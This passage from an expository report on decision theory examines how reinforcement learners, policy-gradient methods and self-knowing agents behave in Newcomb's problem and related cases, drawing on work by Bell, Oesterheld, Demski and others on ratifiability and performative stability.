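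Judged by income, the policy is a poor one, and even causal decision theorists can agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise in which a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, although two-boxing remains the rational act once the boxes are there. In Bell and colleagues' setting the disposition is p, and raising it to 1 earns 10 per round. A value learner cannot reason this way because it estimates the value of each action but not of the disposition. A learner that values whole policies could compare p = 1 with p = 0 directly.

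### Careful cars and Death in Damascus

In Bell and colleagues' main practical example, a company tests a self-driving car by choosing at random each morning whether it will drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so the experiment favours careful driving.

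The company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off and refuse them right of way. Journeys become much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite real reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars.

The trial's figures are exploration-only estimates, and they are correct for the traffic in which the company ran the trial. They show what happens if this car drives carefully today, given what people now expect of it, but the company needed to know what would happen once people expected careful driving. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem corresponds to a driving style that lets other drivers cut in without risk. Giving way may always be the better response to a car that is already cutting in, but a reputation for giving way encourages more drivers to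 cut in.

Bell and colleagues think most real problems are only partly like this. Most of a car's surroundings respond to what the car does, not to its policy, so ordinary learning methods will often work reasonably well.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one available, as in *Death in Damascus*. Death will come for the agent tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has already chosen the city by predicting the agent's policy. The agent's reward is 10 if it survives and 0 if it dies. An agent that always stays in Damascus or always flees to Aleppo will die. The best policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which gives an even chance of survival. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because under any other, the city the agent is less likely to choose is safer.

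But the usual kind of exploring learner, an ε-greedy agent, cannot reach this policy. It takes the action with the highest estimated value nearly all the time, so it never mixes evenly, and its policy never converges. Bell and colleagues therefore also studied softmax agents, which take each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. The probability rises more sharply at a lower "temperature", and as the temperature falls towards zero the agent takes the highest-valued action almost every time.

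They ran softmax agents on a variant in which dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is again the best one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They tried many cooling rates, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each. The agents reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough, but often missed it if it fell too fast. The tendency towards ratifiable policies helps the learner in this problem, while on Newcomb's problem it leaves the learner with half the income it could have had.

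### Two estimates and three predictors

The theorem describes only where a learner can settle. What the learner does on the way depends on which rounds it averages and on what the predictor reads. The table below uses Bell and colleagues' payoffs and supposes that a fair coin picks the action in exploration rounds:

| What the predictor reads | Learner with exploration-only estimates | Learner with all-rounds estimates |
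|---|---|---|
| the settled choice | two-boxes, because two-boxing looks better by 5 | depends on how it started: mostly one-boxes with brief switches, or keeps two-boxing |
| the policy's probabilities | two-boxes, because two-boxing looks better by 5 | depends on how it started, as above |
| the actual action, coin included | one-boxes, because one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5 | one-boxes, for the same reason |

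If the predictor reads the settled choice, its prediction doesn't depend on the coin. As in the earlier coin example, two-boxing is then ahead by the contents of the transparent box, here 5, in the rounds where the coin makes the choice. If the predictor reads the policy's probabilities, p includes the coin's odds, but the prediction still doesn't depend on how the coin lands, so the gap in those rounds is again 5.

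An exploration-only learner therefore ends up two-boxing against either of these predictors, whatever it did at first. It may change its settled choice along the way, but the coin picks both actions equally often before and after each change, so the changes affect both averages alike. It also learns much faster than with Nozick's amounts, where a similar comparison needed millions of exploration rounds. Here the true difference between the averages is 5, and after 100 exploration rounds chance typically shifts the measured difference by no more than about 1.

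The coin has to choose between both actions. Some ε-greedy agents, including those Bell and colleagues define, explore by taking an action other than their favourite. Such an agent explores two-boxing only while it favours one-boxing, when the box is usually full, and explores one-boxing only while it favours two-boxing, when the box is usually empty. The exploration-only estimates would be near 15 for two-boxing and near 0 for one-boxing, a difference three times the true gap.

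When the predictor foresees the actual action, including the result of the coin toss, the payoff depends only on what the agent does: 10 for one box and 5 for two. Every round gives the same information, so both estimates agree and both learners one-box. Bell and colleagues remark that this version is an ordinary decision process, with no dependence on the policy, as long as the predictor can foresee any randomisation the agent uses. An agent that uses a pseudorandom number generator could be in this position, because if the predictor runs a copy of its program from the same seed, the copy draws the same numbers and makes the same choice.

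One-boxing can have the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor foresees the action with accuracy R, one-boxing pays 10R on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10 × (1 − R), so one-boxing is ahead when R exceeds 0.75. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied unmodified learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and found that they learn the solution that maximises expected utility, which is one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. A causal theorist would still object that the boxes were full or empty before the agent acted, so the rounds in which a coin picks the action no longer measure what the action causes.

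### The learner that keeps changing its mind

The theorem covers learners whose policies converge, so it does not cover what happens to an all-rounds learner that starts out one-boxing. Its policy cannot stay at one-boxing while it explores. The derivation below uses Bell and colleagues' payoffs, but the result is not in their paper.

Suppose the learner faces the predictor that reads the policy's probabilities. Its estimate for each action is the average of every payoff that action has ever brought. Under Bell and colleagues' exploration rule with ε = 0.01, it takes its favourite action in 99% of rounds and the other action in 1%. (The same probabilities arise if a fair coin picks the action in 2% of rounds.) There are then only two policies it can follow:

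| Settled choice | Probability of one-boxing | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | 0.99 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| two-boxing | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

A learner that settles on one-boxing soon has an average of about 9.9 for that action. After 100 rounds or so it explores two-boxing, and probably gets 15. Two-boxing now looks better, so the learner changes its settled choice. But the predictor reads the new policy, and the box is now nearly always empty. With typical payoffs, the record of two-boxing develops like this:

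| Event | Payoff | Average for two-boxing so far |
|---|---|---|
| explores two-boxing for the first time | 15 | 15.0 |
| settles on two-boxing | 5 | 10.0 |
| two-boxes again | 5 | 8.3 |
| returns to one-boxing, and explores about 100 rounds later | 15 | 10.0 |
| settles on two-boxing | 5 | 9.0 |
| returns to one-boxing, and explores about 100 rounds later | 15 | 10.0 |
| settles on two-boxing | 5 | 9.3 |

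Each time the average payoff for two-boxing rises above 9.9, the learner switches to two-boxing, and a round or two at 5 pushes the average down again. Keeping the average near 10 takes about as many payoffs of 5 as of 15. The learner gets 15 when it explores, which happens in 1% of the rounds in which one-boxing is its settled choice, and it gets 5 when two-boxing is its settled choice. Two-boxing is therefore the settled choice in only about 1% of all rounds.

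The exact share follows from setting the two lifetime averages equal. If the learner spends x rounds settled on two-boxing for every round settled on one-boxing, the averages are:

- one-boxing: (0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01x × 0.1) / (0.99 + 0.01x)
- two-boxing: (0.01 × 14.9 + 0.99x × 5.1) / (0.01 + 0.99x)

The two averages are equal when x is about 0.0105, which means that two-boxing is the settled choice in 1.04% of rounds. This balance is stable. If x is slightly lower, two-boxing has the higher average, so the learner two-boxes more. If x is slightly higher, the learner returns to one-boxing. Over time the learner earns about 9.9 per round, nearly as much as the best possible policy. With a million dollars in the opaque box and a thousand in the transparent one, two-boxing is the settled choice in only about one round in 100,000.

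These figures fit theorems by Bell and colleagues about action frequencies, the share of all rounds in which the learner takes each action. The theorems assume that ε shrinks to zero, and they apply even if the policy never converges. One of them shows that if a learner keeps taking several actions, each in a fixed, non-zero share of rounds, then each of those actions must give the same reward when the learner always takes it. Always one-boxing gives 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so if the frequencies converge, the learner must take one of the two actions in almost every round.

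Another theorem limits which action can fade away. If exploration continues and is spread out in a natural way, a fading action must either look no better than the dominant one when the learner explores it, or yield less once it becomes the habit. Two-boxing meets the second condition, since it yields 15 when explored from a one-boxing habit but only 5 as a habit. One-boxing meets the first, since it yields nothing when explored from a two-boxing habit. The theorems therefore allow either action to fade. In the calculation above, the share of rounds settled on two-boxing is close to ε, so it vanishes as ε does. The learner then one-boxes in almost every round, but its policy never converges to one-boxing, because it keeps switching to two-boxing for a round or two at longer and longer intervals.

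Bell and colleagues did observe similar switching in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. In five runs with ε = 0.01 and lifetime averages, the agents kept changing their favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. The researchers suspect, but could not prove, that the move frequencies never converge in this game.

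### Why the starting point matters

A learner that starts out two-boxing has a two-boxing average near 5. When it first explores one-boxing, the box has a 99% chance of being empty. If it is empty, the learner's estimate for one-boxing is 0, and later trials are almost certain to keep it far below 5. If the box is full, the estimate is 10, and the learner switches to one-boxing and begins the cycle described above. So about 99 out of 100 such learners keep two-boxing and earn about 5.05 per round.

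This boundary is the second solution of the equation for the lifetime averages, at x of about 95. When the learner has been settled on one-boxing in fewer than about 1 in 96 of its rounds, two-boxing has the higher average and the learner keeps two-boxing. When the share is higher than that, but one-boxing does not yet make up nearly the whole record, one-boxing has the higher average and the learner goes back to it. This is why the evenly divided record in the earlier coin example favoured one-boxing so strongly when the agent used all its rounds.

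A simple learner chooses at random for a while and then favours whichever action did best. With p = 1/2, one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10, so after 1,000 such rounds the learner settles on two-boxing. The predictor notices, and the average for two-boxing falls from 10 towards 5.1. The average for one-boxing also falls from near 5, because exploring it now pays almost nothing. More generally, as long as the agent's probability of one-boxing has never exceeded 1/2, the expected payoff has never been above 5 for one-boxing or below 5 for two-boxing. A learner that averages over all rounds will then favour one-boxing only by luck.

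The learner must already be one-boxing most of the time before its estimate for one-boxing can become the higher one, and a detail as small as the tie-breaking rule may determine whether it does. Suppose both estimates start at zero. If ties go to one-boxing, the learner's first policy is to one-box with probability 0.99, and it will probably find the box full. If ties go to two-boxing, the learner gets 5 on its first try and will probably never change its policy. The first program earns almost twice as much as the second, although they differ in only one line.

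A similar split appears in a model of evidential reasoning that involves no learning from payoffs. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes Brian Skyrms's model of a person thinking about Newcomb's problem, who keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. The surer they become of what they will do, the less evidence the act gives about the box. Someone who begins undecided drifts towards one-boxing, but stops when the remaining evidence is worth exactly the $1,000 in the transparent box. Someone who begins nearly sure of two-boxing becomes certain of it. The undecided person ends with a stable mixture, whereas the ε-greedy learner jumps between two nearly certain policies. In both models, though, the two actions end up with equal values near one-boxing, and two-boxing is a separate equilibrium.

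The result also depends on how the learner weights past payoffs. A lifetime average hardly responds to one bad round late in a long record, but many practical learners give recent payoffs more weight. An extreme example is a learner that remembers only the latest payoff from each action, with the same payoffs and ε = 0.01. While it is one-boxing, the box is empty in about 1 round in 100. When that happens, its estimate for one-boxing drops to 0 and it switches to two-boxing. It switches back only if it explores one-boxing in a round when the box happens to be full, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. It therefore prefers two-boxing in about 99% of rounds, even if it started out one-boxing.

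## When does learning from reward lead to one-boxing instead?

If a predictor reads a value learner's action probabilities, the learner can settle only on two-boxing. Several writers nevertheless argue that learning from reward teaches evidential behaviour, and so one-boxing. The two claims concern different kinds of learner. A value learner credits a payoff to the action its policy happened to produce, while the learners that end up one-boxing credit it to the whole policy or to the choice that the predictor forecast.

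### Repeating what has paid best

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers a rule known as the law of effect. An agent facing a Newcomb-like problem does whatever high rewards have followed in past problems of a similar structure. Oesterheld shows that this rule amounts to EDT and calls the result trivial to prove. The reasoning is short:

1. The agent calculates the all-rounds estimate for each action a.
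2. If all the rounds pose the same kind of problem, and each action occurs often enough, this estimate approaches E[U | A=a].
3. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, which is the action that EDT recommends.

The rule learns from the payoff that followed each action, whatever the reason for that payoff. Suppose 100 people face Newcomb's problem with Bell and colleagues' payoffs, 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one. Half always one-box and half always two-box, and the predictor knows which is which. The one-boxers get 10 each and the two-boxers get 5, so a newcomer who copies the action with the highest payoff so far will take one box.

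Step 2 requires the link between choice and payoff to stay the same. It does for the newcomer if the predictor forecasts the newcomer's choice as accurately as it forecast everyone else's. The link changes for a learner if the predictor bases its forecast on the learner's own changing policy, because two-boxing then yields 15 as a rare experiment but 5 as a habit. In the group of 100, the predictor forecast every choice correctly, so the record of choices is also a record of forecasts, which isn't true when actions are drawn at random from a policy.

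Evolution can favour one-boxing even if nobody remembers any payoffs. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players from a population of predictors with players from a population whose choices they predict. The predictors can observe a player's type. "Backtrackers" one-box because they take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities, while the other type ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favours the backtrackers, and Albert and Heiner prove that this result does not depend on unusual causal assumptions.

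Suppose each type reproduces in proportion to its payoff, which is 10 for backtrackers and 5 for the others. The ratio of backtrackers to the rest then doubles every generation, so if backtrackers start as one person in a thousand, they are the majority after ten generations. When a backtracker takes both boxes by mistake and gets 15, the payoff helps the backtracking type spread, whereas a value learner would credit it to two-boxing.

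The result depends on the predictors identifying types correctly. A mutant that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would earn 15 every time, so it would spread and the backtrackers would decline.

### Trying out whole policies

Bell and colleagues' payoffs, 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing, give these averages for five policies:

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average for the policy |
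|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never happens | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 10 | never happens | 10 |

A learner that explores over actions compares two payoffs within a row, and two-boxing is ahead by 5 in every row where the learner can compare them. A learner that explores over policies tries each row for a while and compares the figures in the last column, which are highest at p = 1.

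Random choice also makes evidential and causal values equal for policies. If a random device picks the policy before the predictor reads it, nothing else influences which policy the agent has, so E[U | policy] = E[U | do(policy)]. In the diagram A ← S → U, the device sets the disposition S, whereas ordinary exploration sets A. Both theories then recommend the policy of always one-boxing, and a causal theorist can accept this because the policy affects what goes into the box.

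Exploring over policies leads to one-boxing only if the device acts before the predictor does. Suppose the predictor examined the agent last year, and the box is full with probability q whatever policy the agent tries today. A policy then earns 5 + 10q − 5p on average, which is highest at p = 0, so exploring over policies also leads to two-boxing.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, remarks that reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose policies, because the value of one action depends on how the agent will handle the situations that follow. But a value learner builds its policy from separate estimates for each action, and those estimates lead it to two-box. Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes current algorithms.

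Exploring over policies also requires comparing far more options than exploring over actions. An agent that can meet 20 situations, with two actions in each, has 40 action values to estimate but more than a million policies to compare, even if it considers only those that never randomise.

An agent that already knows the rules can score policies without trying them. Aryal and colleagues built such an agent using infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent holds a set of hypotheses, does not always assign probabilities to them, and judges each policy by its worst case in the set. At every step, their agent calculates what it would earn for each of a grid of values of p, the probability of one-boxing, and samples an action from the best policy. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, always one-boxing earns 20α − 11 more on average than always two-boxing, where α is the predictor's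 accuracy. One-boxing is therefore better when α is above 0.55, two-boxing is better when it is below, and every policy earns the same at exactly 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that it therefore had nothing to learn. With the rules known, the worst-case reasoning also seems to play no role, and the result comes from scoring policies. EDT has the same threshold, because it compares 10α for one-boxing with 10 × (1 − α) + 1 for two-boxing. Aryal and colleagues argue that an evidential agent one-boxes for the wrong reason, since it misrepresents the causal structure, but this experiment cannot distinguish the two agents.

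Without the table, an agent could still learn the answer by trying p = 0 and p = 1 in turn. At an accuracy of 0.6, these policies earn 5 and 6 on average, and the agent would need about 200 rounds of each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

### What a policy gradient leaves out

Many learners, including those used to train language models, choose actions from a policy with adjustable parameters θ rather than by estimating the value of each action. They repeatedly shift θ in the direction that raises the expected reward. Adjusting the policy directly could lead such a policy-gradient learner to one-box, but whether it does depends on how it estimates that direction.

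The probability of a sequence of events is the probability of the starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each result. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the effect of θ splits into separate parts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the parts for the starting state and the environment to zero, because neither depends on θ. This leaves the standard estimate:

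slope of expected reward = average of [total reward × sum of the slopes of log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that this formula is attractive because a learner can estimate the slope from samples alone, without a model of the environment.

On Newcomb's problem, with p itself as the parameter, each action contributes its probability, times its average payoff, times the slope of the logarithm of its probability:

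- one-boxing: p × 10p × (1/p) = 10p
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) × (−1/(1 − p)) = −(5 + 10p)

The sum gives an estimated slope of −5, which makes the learner one-box less often. But the policy earns 5 + 5p, so the true slope is +5.

The difference comes from the part that the derivation set to zero. The box is full with probability p, so the environment does depend on the parameter. The average payoff is 15 − 5p when the box is full and 5 − 5p when it is empty, and the same calculation for the box gives:

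- full: p × (15 − 5p) × (1/p) = 15 − 5p
- empty: (1 − p) × (5 − 5p) × (−1/(1 − p)) = −(5 − 5p)

These add up to +10, so the total is −5 + 10 = +5. The learner that ignores the environment's part drifts towards two-boxing from every starting point except p = 1, where it never two-boxes and so never observes the reward for doing so. With a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, it keeps a term of −$1,000 and ignores one of +$1,000,000.

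Dropping the term causes no error if the predictor foresees the action actually sampled from the policy. One-boxing then gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5, whatever p is, so the standard estimate is 10 − 5 = +5.

A learner could include the missing term if it knew how the forecast responds to its policy, but it will often have no way of knowing this. It could instead change p slightly and compare total income per round, for instance 7.5 at p = 0.5 with 8 at p = 0.6. This is again exploration over policies, on a small scale, and it is slow because the difference in income is small. The learner would need about 1,000 rounds at each setting for the difference to be twice its typical error.

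### Training in an environment that reacts

A growing literature studies this situation without mentioning Newcomb's problem. Environments that respond to the learner's policy are called "performative" in this literature. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea from prediction to reinforcement learning. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, so the concept is closely related to ratifiability. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment has reacted.

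The obvious method is repeated retraining. A developer deploys a policy, collects data from the environment under that policy, finds the best policy for those data, deploys it, and repeats the process. On Newcomb's problem, if the first policy always one-boxes, the box is always full, so two-boxing would earn 15 and one-boxing 10. Once the developer deploys two-boxing, the box is always empty, but two-boxing is still better, earning 5 while one-boxing would earn 0. Retraining therefore settles on two-boxing, which earns half as much as the one-boxing policy it replaced.

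Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes an extra regularising term and the environment's response meets certain assumptions. They extended the result to learners that take only gradient steps and to learners with limited samples. Later work allowed for environments that adjust gradually, contaminated data and several competing agents. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all of these extensions still aim for the stable policy, which is in general not the optimal one. The paper aims for the optimal policy instead.

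*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that the pull towards stable policies is common to a broad class of algorithms. It concerns models whose predictions change the data they later receive. Its main theorem is that every learning algorithm with sublinear external regret converges to performative stability. External regret is how much worse the learner has done than the best fixed choice would have done, given the losses that actually occurred. It is sublinear if the average per round shrinks to zero.

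The same logic applies to Newcomb's problem. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, two-boxing would have paid exactly 5 more in every round in which the learner one-boxed. A learner that one-boxes in 99% of rounds therefore has a regret of 4.95 per round, although it earns nearly twice as much as one that always two-boxes. To reduce this regret to zero, it has to stop one-boxing. Many algorithms guarantee low regret, which in effect guarantees two-boxing against a predictor that sees only the learner's probabilities.

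*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything they will observe, whereas Ortega and colleagues recommended treating one's own actions as interventions. A self-predicting agent can treat its actions as evidence about other agents that run similar algorithms, and the paper shows that this allows forms of cooperation that classical agents cannot reach. The results apply to idealised agents that start with a prior over all computable worlds and do not directly describe the learners trained today.

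### The repeated Newcomb problem

The strongest version of the claim that reinforcement learning leads to one-boxing appears in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues there that any reinforcement learning algorithm that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will converge to one-boxing, because one-boxing gives it the money. Such algorithms look causal because they treat their actions as freely set, but they have to learn their causal model from experience, and in the learned model taking one box causes the money to be there. Finnveden agrees that they will one-box but describes this as learning the evidential policy.

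Kosoy adds later in the exchange that a perfect predictor is possible only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor can see the agent's random bits. The problem is harder if the predictor responds to the probability of an action, because the agent can hardly discover this dependence by experience. Kosoy also accepts that an agent will converge to two-boxing if the predictor only analyses its source code and ignores its choices. With these qualifications, the claim that "any reinforcement learning algorithm" one-boxes fits Bell and colleagues' later theorem. It holds against a predictor that foresees the action, random bits included, but not against one that responds to the policy's probabilities.

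Kosoy and Abram Demski also discuss a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. Kosoy expects the agent to one-box, since one-boxing for long enough leads the predictor to fill the box. Demski objects that an agent might care too little about later rounds. It would then two-box every time while wishing it were the sort of agent that predictably one-boxes.

Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, and the agent values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now. One-boxing gives up 5 now and adds 10 to the next round's payoff, whatever the agent then does. It is worthwhile if 10γ exceeds 5, which means γ must exceed 0.5. With the original dollar amounts, γ only has to exceed 0.001. A causal agent would make the same calculation, because here one-boxing causes the next box to be full. A learner that looks only at the current round's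 payoff would miss this benefit.

Kosoy thinks an impatient agent is right to two-box because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski replies that the predictor might predict accurately even in the first round, by reasoning about similar cases before play begins. If so, an agent that could be relied on to one-box would be better off from the start. Kosoy asks how the agent could know that the predictor is accurate. If it found out by meeting many such predictors, it would again have learned that one-boxing earns more money. They do not fully resolve this, but Demski agrees that learning leads to one-boxing when the predictor is perfect, however impatient the agent is.

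### When an overseer estimates the reward

So far the reward has been the money in the boxes. In practice, a person or a program often scores what a learner does, and Oesterheld's 2019 paper shows that the scoring can determine whether the learner one-boxes. In the paper, an overseer rewards an agent according to the utility the overseer expects to result. Two natural formulas for this reward are E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)], each also conditioned on any other information the overseer has.

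If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] give the same reward, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the action, the formula the overseer uses determines what the agent does. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time and the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, an overseer who uses E[U | a] will give a reward of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. One who uses E[U | do(a)] will always give 1,000 more for two-boxing.

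Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and does not discuss how it learns, but the setup has a simple consequence for a learner that explores. The learner's reward depends only on its action, so an action earns the same reward whether the learner chose it or a coin did. Estimates of each action's reward are therefore the same whether they use only the exploration rounds or all rounds. If the overseer uses E[U | a], even a learner that learns only from its exploration rounds will one-box.

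Causal theorists agree that, once the agent has acted, E[U | a] is the best estimate of how much utility there will be. But if the overseer uses this estimate as the reward, the agent learns to one-box. An overseer who believes in CDT and wants to teach two-boxing therefore has to give rewards that they regard as inaccurate.

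## Does knowing one's own strategy make the two theories agree?

Unlike the learners described so far, an agent that already knows the rules of its problem doesn't need to explore to find out what its actions are worth. In 2017 Abram Demski proved that if such an agent also knows its own strategy (its policy), evidential and causal decision theory allow it exactly the same choices.

### The theorem

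The theorem represents a decision problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Both agents receive the same network, but the causal agent reads the arrows as causes, while the evidential agent uses only the probabilities. Demski insists on a shared network because informal comparisons often give one agent a causal diagram and the other a set of probabilities without checking that the two are consistent.

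If an agent could observe every parent of its action, the action would give it no further evidence about what lies upstream, and the theories could not disagree. A disagreement therefore needs a hidden parent, such as the disposition S in Newcomb's problem. Demski places a new variable D, the agent's policy, between the two:

S → D → A

The payoff U can depend on all three. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

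- Exploration: the policy gives every action a probability of at least ε.
- Self-knowledge: the agent knows D when it values its actions.
- No other parent: D is the only variable with an arrow to A.

Both agents also follow the same rule of choice, which is that only an action with the highest expected utility may have a probability above ε. Let s stand for the state of everything that the action does not affect, including any forecast already made. The proof is then short:

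1. An evidential agent that knows its policy is d values action a at Σ P(s | a, d) × U(a, s, d).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(s | a, d) = P(a | s, d) × P(s | d) / P(a | d).
3. D is the only parent of A, so P(a | s, d) = P(a | d). These two terms cancel, which leaves P(s | a, d) = P(s | d).
4. The sum in step 1 is therefore Σ P(s | d) × U(a, s, d), which is also E[U | do(A=a), D=d], the value that a causal agent with the same knowledge assigns.

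D screens off the action from everything upstream, so every action has the same value under both theories. A policy that satisfies the rule of choice for one agent therefore satisfies it for the other.

For Newcomb's problem, suppose ε is 0.01 and the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. An agent that knows its policy will assign these values under either theory:

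| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing has the higher value in every row, so the agents can one-box with a probability of only 0.01. Both end up with the policy in the last row and earn about $11,000 on average. That policy is a ratifiable one with a small amount of exploration added.

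Demski accepts that this is a poor result. The same reasoning leads both kinds of agent to defect against a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, if the copy uses its own random device. Demski concludes that such problems need a different kind of solution, such as choosing a policy before the problem arises, and that improving how agents value single actions will not solve them.

### Exploring without self-knowledge

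Exploration has only a small role in the proof. It keeps P(a | d) in step 2 above zero, so the evidential agent never divides by zero. The causal agent doesn't need exploration. Self-knowledge and the assumption that A has no other parent together remove the correlation.

In the earlier example of Newcomb's problem with a coin, an evidential agent that did not know its settled choice would use the all-rounds estimates and strongly prefer one-boxing, even though it explores. Once it knows its settled choice, it also knows what is in the box, and it prefers two-boxing.

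*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski's search for a sound version of the smoking case, describes agents that explore but cannot observe themselves. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoking is worth 10 to the smoke-lovers and −1 to the others. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to find and destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and being destroyed is worth −100 to any robot. Each robot uses its own utility function to calculate the value of an action, but the part of the robot that holds its beliefs has no access to that function. A robot can therefore learn which kind it is only from what it does.

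A causal smoke-lover smokes, because smoking has no effect on the hunter. An evidential smoke-lover cannot smoke regularly, since smoking would then be strong evidence that it is about to be destroyed. It also cannot smoke only when exploring, since smoking would then be no evidence of this and it would choose to smoke. A reader's formula in the comments gives the smoking rate at which it is indifferent as 1.5 times the exploration rate ε, when ε is small. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover instead of 50%. The extra 10 percentage points of risk lower its expected utility by 10, which cancels the pleasure of smoking.

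If the robot knew that it was a smoke-lover, it would expect the hunter to destroy it anyway, and both theories would recommend smoking. But the case does not clearly favour CDT. In another commenter's version, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that he won't, while not smoking is worth 0. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed values smoking at −40 and abstains. An evidential one treats smoking as evidence that it is a smoke-lover, since hardly any other kind of robot would smoke, so it smokes and gains 10. A third commenter replies that abstaining is right for a robot that knows so little about itself.

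### How exact the self-knowledge must be

Demski also proves a version of the theorem for agents that know their policy only approximately. If the agent gives positive probability only to policies very close to its true one, an action is only weak evidence about which of those policies the agent has. The difference between the two theories' values shrinks to zero as the self-knowledge becomes exact.

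In Newcomb's problem, the two theories agree only if the agent knows its own strategy very precisely. Suppose an agent thinks that its probability of one-boxing is either 50.5% or 49.5%, with equal chances, and that the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only in the first case. This agent knows its own probabilities to within about 1%. The opaque box is full with probability 0.505 if the agent one-boxes and 0.495 if it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth $505,000 and two-boxing $496,000, so an evidential agent still prefers one box. The theories would agree only if the gap between the two possible probabilities were less than about a tenth as large, because the transparent box holds only a thousandth of the million.

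The order in which the agent learns things also matters. A commenter on Demski's theorem pointed out that an agent might consider an action first and infer its policy from that action. The action would then be evidence about D, and through D about everything upstream, so the agent would follow ordinary EDT. Demski's agent must know its policy before it values its actions, although those values are supposed to determine the policy. It therefore has to find a policy that is still a best choice once it knows it has that policy. Demski suggests that it could do this by studying its own source code, by learning from experience how it behaves, or by searching directly for such a policy.

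### Valuing policies instead of actions

The agents in the theorem have policies, but they compare the values of actions. If they compared the values of policies, the disagreement could return. Suppose the predictor examined the agent's disposition S last year, and that S also influences which policy the agent adopts:

D ← S → U

This is the diagram from the start of the report, with the policy in place of the action, so the theories disagree for the same reason. To an evidential agent, adopting the policy of always one-boxing is evidence of a disposition that the predictor rewarded. A causal agent ignores that evidence and adopts the policy of always two-boxing. (As before, both agents adopt one-boxing if the predictor reads the policy itself.)

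Self-knowledge cannot remove this second disagreement. An agent that knows its policy is d gives every other policy a probability of zero, so the evidential value of any other policy is undefined (0/0). Actions do not have this problem, because exploration leaves every action possible. Demski gives this as the reason for valuing actions rather than policies, although a later note to the argument describes the reasoning as much too fast.

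### The older form of the argument

Demski calls the proofs versions of the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. In the smoking case, the agent notices a desire to smoke. Eells argued that a rational agent always has something equivalent to notice, a "metatickle", which is a fact about its own beliefs and desires. Whatever the predictor examined can influence a rational choice only through these, so, as Huttegger explains, an agent that knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. In Demski's network, D has the role of the metatickle.

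Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism is closer still. Jeffrey advised agents to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". Sobel points out in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) that this requires a distinction between a decision and the act that normally follows it. To test a decision, the agent supposes that it has made the decision and asks whether some other act would then have a higher evidential value. The comparison makes sense only if the agent might fail to carry out the decision. Jeffrey relied on accidents such as a stroke to make that possible, while Demski relies on exploration.

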